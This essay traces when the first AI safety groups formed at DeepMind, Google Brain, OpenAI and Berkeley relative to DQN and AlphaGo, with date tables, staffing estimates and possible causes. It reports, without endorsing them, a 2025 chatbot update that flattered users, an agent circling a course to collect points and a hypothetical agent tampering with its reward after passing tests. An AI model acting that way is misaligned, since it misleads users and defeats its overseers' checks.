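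The same kind of feedback causes problems when people use it for questions that do have a right answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users could more easily tell whether they liked a reply than whether it was true or good for them.

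This was a milder form of the robot's fake grasp, with far more judges. There was also no equivalent of the white lines, since users often ask for advice precisely because they cannot judge the answer. Christiano's list of the problems he most wanted people to work on had included how to train AI to give correct answers where human judges cannot easily check them. His suggestions included giving the judges better tools and having AI systems help them evaluate answers.

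## How long after DQN and AlphaGo the groups appeared

All four organisations had released a first technical safety paper by 21 June 2016, about 30 months after DeepMind posted the DQN preprint and three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Named groups with their own staff mostly came later, but DeepMind made its first safety hire around 2013, possibly before the preprint.

### The intervals

From 19 December 2013, the date of the DQN preprint, to 21 June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues submitted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is 915 days. An average month has 30.44 days, so the interval is

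915 / 30.44 = 30.06, or about 30 months.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared 98 days, or 3.2 months, after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. The table gives the other intervals to the nearest month. If only the month of an event is certain, the calculation uses the middle of that month. "Before" means the event preceded the landmark.

| Event | Date, and how certain it is | Months after DQN preprint (19 Dec 2013) | After DQN in *Nature* (26 Feb 2015) | After AlphaGo's announcement (27 Jan 2016) | After the Lee Sedol match (15 Mar 2016) |
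|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind** | | | | | |
| First, part-time safety hire | About 2013 (memory) | 0–12 before | 14–26 before | 25–37 before | 26–38 before |
| Paper on interrupting agents | 1 June 2016 (exact) | 29 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Report of three hires into the safety group | 25 November 2016 (exact) | 35 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | November 2017 (month) | 47 | 33 | 22 | 20 |
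| **Google Brain, with OpenAI** | | | | | |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 21 June 2016 (exact) | 30 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| **Berkeley** | | | | | |
| First version of the CIRL paper | 9 June 2016 (exact) | 30 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| CHAI launches | 29 August 2016 (exact) | 32 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| CHAI's first research scientist | March 2018 (month) | 51 | 37 | 26 | 24 |
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| OpenAI launches | 11 December 2015 (exact) | 24 | 9 | 2 before | 3 before |
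| Amodei joins | About July 2016 (memory) | 31 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Christiano joins permanently, making a team of two | January 2017 (month) | 37 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| **OpenAI and DeepMind** | | | | | |
| Joint experiment on human preferences | 13 June 2017 (exact) | 42 | 28 | 17 | 15 |

Counting from the DQN preprint instead of the end of the Lee Sedol match adds 27 months to every interval. Accounts that say safety groups appeared "soon after" the breakthroughs and those that say "years after" may differ only in which landmark they count from.

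The DeepMind date, 25 November 2016, is the day Business Insider reported the three hires. They had already joined an existing group by then, so the group appeared at most 35 months after DQN and eight months after AlphaGo. The interruption paper's date is the day MIRI announced it, almost four weeks after the conference accepted it.

Of the two dates given from memory, Amodei's is more reliable than Legg's. Amodei had joined OpenAI only about a year before he told Wiblin the date, so he is unlikely to have been wrong by more than a month or two. Legg was looking back ten years when he spoke to Patel. The table's range for his date covers all of 2013, and the true date could lie outside it.

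Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists *AI Safety Gridworlds* under 5 March 2017, eight months too early. Fortune (2017) covered the tests on 12 December 2017, about two weeks after the paper came out. Using the March date would shorten the interval between the DQN preprint and the gridworlds paper to 39 months and wrongly place the paper before DeepMind's joint experiment with OpenAI.

### Which date counts as the start

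If a first technical paper counts as the start, the four organisations started at almost the same time. DeepMind's paper on interruption, Berkeley's on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the joint paper by Google Brain and OpenAI appeared within 20 days of one another, too close together for any of them to have been a response to another. The order also doesn't show which laboratory took up safety first, since a slow reviewer could have changed it.

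The first safety hires are much further apart. DeepMind made its first in about 2013, and OpenAI made its first in mid-2016, counting either Christiano's internship in May or Amodei's permanent job in about July. Google Brain made no known safety hire. Measured this way, DeepMind's group appeared at about the same time as the DQN preprint or before it, and OpenAI's appeared 29 to 31 months after it.

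If a safety team needs at least two people whose stated main job is safety, DeepMind had one by November 2016, at most 35 months after the DQN preprint, and OpenAI had one in January 2017, about 37 months after it. Google Brain never clearly met this standard. Berkeley is hard to place because professors and doctoral students did most of the early work. The interval is 32 months if CHAI counts from its launch, or 51 months if it counts from March 2018, when it got its first research scientist according to Timelines. March 2018 seems too late, since CHAI's students had already published several safety papers.

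The first public use of the name is a poor guide to when OpenAI's safety team formed. The earliest known public mention of "OpenAI's safety team" is from 13 June 2017, five months after the team had two members. Job titles can be even more misleading. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), a podcast page dated 29 November 2017, calls Amodei the team lead for safety research, a position he seems to have held for about 16 months by then. The host had recorded the interview a few months before releasing it.

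OpenAI's founding is the most debatable starting point. OpenAI launched 47 days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, and its founders had promised to share AI only as widely as was safe. If this stated purpose counts as a safety effort, that effort cannot have been a reaction to the AlphaGo news. But OpenAI launched without anyone whose job was safety, so its founding date is better evidence of the founders' intentions than of when safety research began.

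The most useful definition of a safety group requires at least two people, because this excludes both a promise to form one and a lone part-time researcher. Two laboratories met that definition, about three years after the DQN preprint and eight to ten months after the Lee Sedol match. The paper dates are better evidence of when researchers had started technical work, although they show only when the work was finished.

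### How long the preparation took

Papers, grants and hires take months, so the intervals in the table overstate how long people took to act. The submission history of *Concrete Problems* records the submission time to the minute (13:37 UTC) but not when work on the paper began.

Amodei told Baum, in the interview that Conn published, that he and his co-authors "spent a bunch of time" working together on the paper. Winning support at Google Brain took a "whole long period", according to Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, a machine transcript of the Anthropic founders' conversation. Amodei was still at Baidu on 28 April 2015, so if he began the paper at Google, as he remembers, it took less than 14 months. If he is also right that he was already writing it in 2015, it took at least about six months.

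CHAI took somewhat less time to set up. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work several times, but talks about a new centre became concrete only after it made AI risk a major priority early in 2016. Timelines lists that decision before an event on 6 May 2016. CHAI launched on 29 August, so the concrete talks, the grant and the announcement took at most about eight months, or less than four if the talks began in May.

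A university grant also takes time to produce research. The Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but AI Impacts assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes several months to get through university administration. CHAI therefore launched after the decision to create it, but probably before much of the work that its grant paid for.

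Hiring was slow as well. Christiano was an intern at OpenAI by late May 2016 but did not join permanently until about January 2017. He had been working on a doctorate, which Filan says he finished in 2017. One of Anthropic's founders, unnamed in the transcript, recalled hesitating for about six months before joining OpenAI. The founder wanted to help with AI safety, but some advisers had said that this required great skill in decision theory. OpenAI's staff replied that an engineer could help too.

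The joint experiment took less than a year in its final form, though Christiano had been writing about the underlying idea since 2015. Amodei, who persuaded him to use human judges, had arrived about 11 months before the results came out.

DeepMind's ethics unit, which was separate from its safety group, took longest to appear. DeepMind announced it in October 2017, almost 19 months after the Lee Sedol match. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months by then, which puts the start of planning around April 2016, about a month after the match.

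These cases suggest that a typical safety project needed six to twelve months of preparation. This estimate is rough because it is based on a handful of projects, several of the dates come from memory, and abandoned projects are not included.

*Concrete Problems* appeared 30 months after the DQN preprint and five months after AlphaGo's announcement. Subtracting the preparation time puts the start of the work 18 to 24 months after the preprint, which is still a long delay, and one to seven months before the announcement. The timing is less clear for CHAI, whose concrete talks could have begun in January 2016, before the AlphaGo news, or as late as early May, after the match.

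DeepMind's own staff could react to the win over Fan Hui from October 2015, so the interval for them must be calculated separately. According to Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo, DeepMind held back the news to coincide with the paper in *Nature*. The paper on interrupting agents appeared four months after the public announcement but almost eight months after the Fan Hui match. An insider would have had time to see the result and then prepare a paper, though nothing indicates that Orseau did so. The DQN team also saw its results before outsiders could read the preprint.

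### How many people worked on safety

A start date doesn't show how large a team was. Assigning two people to safety is different from assigning 50, even if both teams start on the same day.

The best worldwide figures for 2016 come from AI Impacts' February 2017 survey, which mainly counted money. The survey covered organisations that described themselves as working on AI safety, or that others in the field named, and estimated what share of their work was relevant. For the companies, the estimates came from asking some of their researchers and people outside them how much time each person spent on safety.

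His staff figures cover the largest technical groups at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three to four full-time staff. He gave 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI and Google Brain, but didn't make clear whether this was for each of them or for both together. The total is between 10.5 and 14. This leaves out people working on AI safety at Berkeley and FHI, and academics with Future of Life Institute grants.

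Spending gives a rough estimate of how many people worked on AI safety in total. AI Impacts estimated that more than 50 organisations spent $6.56 million on it in 2016, twice as much as in 2015. It assumed that a researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the money would have paid for about 22 people. If the average was $100,000, because many were students or worked for small non-profits, it would have paid for about 66. The equivalent of a few dozen people therefore probably worked full-time on AI safety in 2016, including on strategy and outreach.

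No worldwide headcount for 2017 seems to exist. AI Impacts forecast spending of $10.5 million, which it called "a very loose guess", and the same arithmetic gives 35 to 105 people. The laboratories' share was still small. OpenAI had two safety researchers in July and expected a third within weeks. DeepMind's gridworlds paper had eight authors in November, but one was Legg, whose main job was not safety research. The two teams together probably had about ten people at the end of the year.

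A mistake about the length of CHAI's grant can distort such estimates. Timelines spreads the $5.56 million over two years, which would be about $2.8 million a year, or more than 40% of the field's 2016 spending. The grant covered five years, according to *UC Berkeley* (2016), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI itself, so the true share is about 17%.

The new groups also added fewer people to the field than they employed. AI Impacts noted that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute. Krakovna and Leike, for example, both had ties to these institutes. Such moves don't increase the total number of safety researchers, but they can still matter because they give researchers colleagues who build the most advanced systems and the computing power to experiment on those systems.

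By 2025 about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety research, and another 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical safety work. The technical figure is more than 40 times the 10.5 to 14 people in AI Impacts' largest groups, but this ratio exaggerates the growth because the 2025 count covers about 70 organisations. The count is also uncertain because its compiler searched for organisations online and estimated their staff from their websites and published research. This probably missed many people at universities and companies that don't call their work AI safety. The list includes ten people at CHAI, but a researcher there put the number nearer 18.

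The 2025 list gives recent staff sizes, so it does not show how large the groups were in 2016. The organisations on it that date from 2016 or earlier have 108 technical staff between them, several times the number in AI Impacts' largest groups. Comparing the same laboratory at two dates is safer. The list has 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, compared with three or four and about one at the end of 2016, which suggests that DeepMind's safety staff grew roughly eight- to tenfold.

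A count of papers avoids some of these problems, though it starts later. An automated search of machine-learning conference papers classified nine of the 2,701 accepted in 2019 (0.3%) as safety research, and 370 of the 8,905 accepted in 2024 (4.2%). Safety was thus still a tiny part of published machine learning in 2019, three years after the laboratories and Berkeley had begun. Some of the increase may come from a broader idea of safety research, since work on chatbot reliability had hardly any equivalent in 2019.

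At AI Impacts' figure of $300,000 a person, OpenAI's two safety researchers cost about $600,000 a year, or 6% of each $10 million instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant. A team of 50 would have cost $15 million a year, more than twice what the whole field spent in 2016. Two people could write an important paper with colleagues elsewhere, as Christiano and Amodei did, but they could not work on all five problems in *Concrete Problems* at once, and the team would have halved if either had left.

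The number of safety researchers grew slowly until about 2020 and much faster afterwards, reaching the equivalent of an estimated 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022. If the response to DQN and AlphaGo is dated to when the field had hundreds of researchers, rather than its first two or three, it came more than eight years after the DQN preprint and about six years after the Lee Sedol match.

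## Why the groups formed when they did

The groups' first papers came out about three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so DeepMind's game results may have alarmed researchers into action. Three other changes between 2013 and 2016 could also explain the timing. Researchers gained agents they could experiment on, a book and a conference made the subject more respectable, and a large funder decided to pay for it. Each explanation would lead us to expect different people to act first and do different things, so the four cases help to tell them apart.

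### Did DQN and AlphaGo change people's minds?

If the game results persuaded the founders of these groups to work on safety, we would expect them to have become concerned only after 2013 and to name the games as the reason.

Advances in deep reinforcement learning changed Jan Leike's methods, but he had been interested in AGI safety since about 2012, when he was a master's student working on software verification. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said that he had chosen theory for his doctorate because nobody knew what AGI would look like. He studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes, and which therefore cannot run on any real machine. AlphaGo and the *Nature* paper on DQN then convinced him that deep reinforcement learning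 "was going somewhere", and he moved to experiments.

Shane Legg's concern was older still. He told Patel that he formed his expectations about AI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil predicted that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and Legg inferred that people would find algorithms to exploit them. By 2011 he was publicly forecasting human-level AI for around 2028. His concern about safety did not depend on either landmark, and he was already looking for safety researchers in about 2013.

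Dario Amodei moved from biophysics into AI, which he told Wiblin was by then "really working in a way that it hadn't worked" when he began his doctorate. He was describing the whole field, but his interest in safety began with speech recognition. Other founders of Anthropic also remembered being impressed by progress outside games. In a conversation that Anthropic published, one of them, a former journalist, recalled graphing progress in image recognition in 2014 and noticing in 2015 that every AI paper had begun to mention graphics chips. He took printed papers home to read, including Amodei's from Baidu. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, was persuaded after Amodei showed him enough results to convince him that the models were very general.

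This testimony suggests that deep learning as a whole persuaded people more than the two game-playing programs did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the recent results that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought researchers found most impressive. On a standard image-recognition test, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Deep Speech 2, a Baidu system whose development Amodei had helped to lead, beat human transcribers on three of four tests. The list also included the Atari system and AlphaGo, but Karnofsky thought it debatable whether AlphaGo should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

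Legg said AlphaGo "changed some people's minds" but didn't say whose. In the same answer, he called the image-recognition results very influential in attracting investment. Stuart Russell is not known to have linked the Berkeley centre's founding to either game result, and he had proposed its central idea, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998.

### Agents that researchers could watch fail

People may have worried about safety for years and been waiting for something to experiment on. If so, safety experiments should have begun soon after trainable agents became available, starting at the laboratories that built those agents.

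OpenAI's boat race experiment (December 2016), its joint work with DeepMind on human preferences (June 2017), and DeepMind's gridworlds (November 2017) all used learning methods that researchers had developed for other purposes.

Leike explained in the Future of Life Institute interview why this mattered to a theorist. Mathematicians can prove how long an agent will take to learn if it keeps its value estimates in a table. If it approximates them instead, the guarantees disappear, and learning can break down even in a world with two states and a simple linear approximation. Deep networks are even harder to analyse, and many clever people had long tried to supply the missing theory. Leike decided it was more productive to "just take some agents that existed" and make gradual progress by building things.

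Leike also compared OpenAI's boat with AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol. No human would have played that move or circled the lagoon as the boat did, but the move turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo's goal was to win, which was what its designers wanted, whereas the boat's goal was to collect points. Forbidding surprising behaviour in general would also rule out the good surprises, so Leike concluded that researchers had to get the goal right.

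But the groups' first papers did not need these agents. The papers on interruption and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning relied on theorems, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contained no experiments. Orseau and Armstrong could have proved their results about Q-learning and Sarsa years before DQN. The availability of these agents therefore explains the groups' work from late 2016 onwards much better than it explains why they formed.

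Progress in machine learning may also have changed which theorems people wanted to prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up machine learning in 2016 too, although it had no laboratory and its earlier work hadn't depended on any particular kind of AI. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the new agenda, assumed that advanced AI would resemble current machine learning and might arrive within a couple of decades.

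One problem on the agenda was how a system could notice that its training had left a question open. A program that has seen only house cats and dogs cannot know whether people count a wild cat as a cat. In an existing method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the program considers the models that have fitted its data so far. Each model h gives a probability h(x) that a new image x shows a cat. The program asks a person for the answer whenever two of these models disagree by more than a set tolerance ε:

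|h₁(x) − h₂(x)| > ε.

The person's answer then helps rule out bad models. If there are only a few candidates, the program can nearly always avoid serious mistakes without asking too often. But the method assumes that one of the candidates is correct, which MIRI's speaker considered unrealistic because the real world is too complicated for any of them to match. Researchers could study all of this with pen and paper. MIRI's change of direction therefore supports the view that machine learning's progress persuaded people, and shows that they could respond to it without running experiments.

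In May 2016 Open Philanthropy used DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, to explain to a general audience how a much more capable agent might tamper with its own reward, perhaps after behaving well in every test.

### A book and a conference

Embarrassment may instead have held people back. If so, we would expect those who already knew the arguments to have acted once respected outsiders took the arguments seriously, and safety researchers to have become easier to hire.

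Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, described such a change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and criticised them at length in 2012. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he took this to mean that the experts had a strong objection they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that they distinguished between tools, which give people answers, and agents, which act on their own. If people could build powerful AI as a tool, MIRI's worries about agents might not apply.

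In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no such objection, and that many were simply uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. The reception of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gave him a way to check. He had skimmed the book beforehand and expected researchers to ignore it or pan it, since its message was close to what MIRI had been saying without success. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's was a problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no researcher use his distinction between tools and agents.

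Karnofsky said the reception of Bostrom's book changed his views most dramatically. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 also had a major effect. Reports from the meeting convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments, though he thought the open letter that followed was too broadly worded to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. Deep learning and reinforcement learning influenced him less, but they made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it would be hard to see why such systems acted as they did. By early 2015, about a year before the AlphaGo announcement, he believed the risk was real.

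Karnofsky's summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September 2016, is unusually good testimony because he explained in detail how he had been wrong and wrote while events were fairly recent. But it is one person's account, and he was a funder rather than a researcher.

OpenAI's founders fit the same pattern. Elon Musk warned publicly in October 2014 and Sam Altman in February 2015, within months of the book and well before AlphaGo. DeepMind fits only in part. Legg, Leike and the unnamed first hire were all interested in safety before 2014, so they cannot have got the idea from the book. The book may have made it easier to act on that interest, since the researcher of 2013 would work on safety only part-time, while DeepMind hired three people for its safety group in 2016.

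The evidence that the stigma had lifted by then is mixed. One of the founders in the Anthropic conversation remembered 2014 as a time when "there were just some things you couldn't say", and thought the attitude had lasted until about 2022. In spring 2016, Open Philanthropy made a particular effort to find sceptics when it asked 35 researchers outside its own circle for their views. It spoke to 25 of the 35 and met fewer strong sceptics than expected. Most people seemed not to have thought about the subject much. A few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably understated the scepticism in the field.

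Not everyone who founded a safety effort accepted Bostrom's picture. Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it likely would. He thought the chance of things turning out fine was perhaps above 50%. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue. This position was easier to defend among engineers, the audience for *Concrete Problems*.

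The Asilomar conference of January 2017 came too late to explain why the groups formed. By then they had all published their first papers, the Berkeley centre was just over four months old, and DeepMind had a named group. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI permanently that month, but he had already been an intern there.

### Open Philanthropy's decision

If a lack of money delayed these groups, those that depended on grants should have formed soon after a funder offered one, while those inside rich companies should not have had to wait for a grant.

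Open Philanthropy published its plans for 2016 on 29 April and its case for making AI risk a major priority on 6 May. The case appeared 100 days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo and 52 days after the match with Lee Sedol, but most of the thinking behind it came before either event. During 2015, Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants and had hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and Karnofsky had changed his mind about how soon to expect very powerful AI. By 6 May 2016, the staff had also spent a couple of months discussing their plans with researchers. AlphaGo may have added some urgency to a process that was already under way.

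Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability:

- **Importance.** Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By this he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- **Neglectedness.** Few people with a strong technical background worked on the risks. Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants, but he was now putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on that scale.
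- **Tractability.** This had long been Karnofsky's main doubt, because he expected today's methods to be obsolete by the time AI became dangerous. The 20-year estimate weakened that objection, and conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were technical problems worth working on already.

At first Open Philanthropy mostly committed senior staff time, because few groups were ready to take its money. It proposed funding academic centres, among other things.

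Berkeley fits this explanation well, because Russell was waiting for a large grant and announced his centre less than four months after the 6 May post. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often paid for new academic centres.

Open Philanthropy's grants do not explain why the company teams formed. DeepMind and Google Brain had Google's money. OpenAI had pledges of $1 billion, and its safety team had two members before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017. Karnofsky counted six heavily funded AI laboratories that had started since 2010, including DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. The success of deep learning drew money into such laboratories, and some of that money later paid for safety researchers. Landmark results in deep learning may therefore have helped to create safety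 jobs even if they changed nobody's mind about safety.

MIRI's experience shows that Open Philanthropy's funding depended on what machine-learning researchers thought. MIRI had worked on the problem for longer than any of the four groups. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it received $500,000 in 2016, less than a tenth of Berkeley's five-year grant. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and found its quality hard to judge. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of one piece of MIRI's work.

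### Inside a company or at a university

These causes affected companies and universities differently. A company laboratory could start a safety team by hiring two or three people, and it already had the agents, computers and engineers. At Berkeley, Russell had to wait for a grant, and much of the early work was theory that needed little computing.

Leike told the Future of Life Institute that alignment researchers should belong to the project that builds AGI and understand its technology in detail. He expected safety to come from the way developers combine many learned parts into one system and train it, so he didn't think researchers could add it at the end or supply it from outside as theory. His argument supports DeepMind's and OpenAI's practice of having safety researchers inside the company, though as a DeepMind employee he had an obvious interest in it.

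Researchers at Berkeley's centre had more freedom than those in companies because they didn't have to fit their work around a product, and five years of funding made it easier to recruit people and plan ahead. But Russell depended heavily on a single funder, while safety researchers in a company depended on its leaders, who could reassign the staff or close the team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team in 2024. Pieter Abbeel worked in both settings, as one of the Berkeley centre's founding investigators while he was at OpenAI.

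### How independent were the four groups?

Many of the same people appear in more than one of the four cases:

| Person | Where they worked in 2016–2017 | Other connections |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain, then OpenAI | Adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Adviser to Open Philanthropy; later at OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley (as a student), then OpenAI | Adviser to Open Philanthropy |
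| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley and OpenAI | Co-author of Berkeley's first safety papers |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI, then Google Brain | Co-author with DeepMind's team |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, then OpenAI | Later at DeepMind |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Earlier theoretical work with MIRI; later at OpenAI |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Daniel Dewey | Open Philanthropy | Earlier roles at FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute |

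Some of the people involved knew each other personally. Amodei and Olah had neighbouring desks at Google Brain. In the Anthropic conversation one founder, apparently Amodei's sister Daniela, said she had introduced him to Greg Brockman, her former boss at the payments company Stripe, when Brockman was starting OpenAI. Legg told Patel he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him about AGI safety on and off. OpenAI and DeepMind were competitors, but they were cooperating closely on safety by July 2017, according to Wiblin.

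The funder belonged to the same circle. Karnofsky wrote that the advisers he had consulted most about the future of AI were Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He called them close friends and acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample. All three were about to publish *Concrete Problems*. On 24 June 2016, three days after the paper came out, Open Philanthropy added a link to it in the part of its May post that argued there was useful technical work to do. Karnofsky had admitted in that post that he might be in an "echo chamber". The advisers may have been right, but their paper is not independent evidence for their advice.

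This affects how much anyone can infer from the dates. If four groups of strangers had each published on safety in the same three weeks, some outside event would be the obvious explanation. These people read one another's drafts and moved between one another's employers, so one group's decision could easily prompt another's. Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related observations is worth. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

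n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Four groups with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 4/2.5, or 1.6. Nobody can measure the correlation between these four, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly connections of this kind shrink the evidence. In MIRI's talk, the speaker made a similar point about research, saying that agreement is more reassuring when it comes from relatively independent approaches.

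The shared circle cannot by itself explain why the groups formed when they did. By 2016, Legg and Amodei had known each other for about a decade, and MIRI and FHI had been making their case for at least as long. Something else must have changed in the mid-2010s, most likely deep learning's progress and the reception of Bostrom's book. Once a few people were ready to act, their connections probably led the groups to form closer together in time than they otherwise would have.

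Google Brain and OpenAI are best treated as one case, because they shared a first paper and its lead author moved from one to the other within weeks. DeepMind and Berkeley more plausibly had separate origins, since Legg was trying to hire safety researchers by about 2013 and Russell had worked on inferring people's goals since the 1990s. That leaves about three starting points instead of four, two of them older than the DQN preprint.
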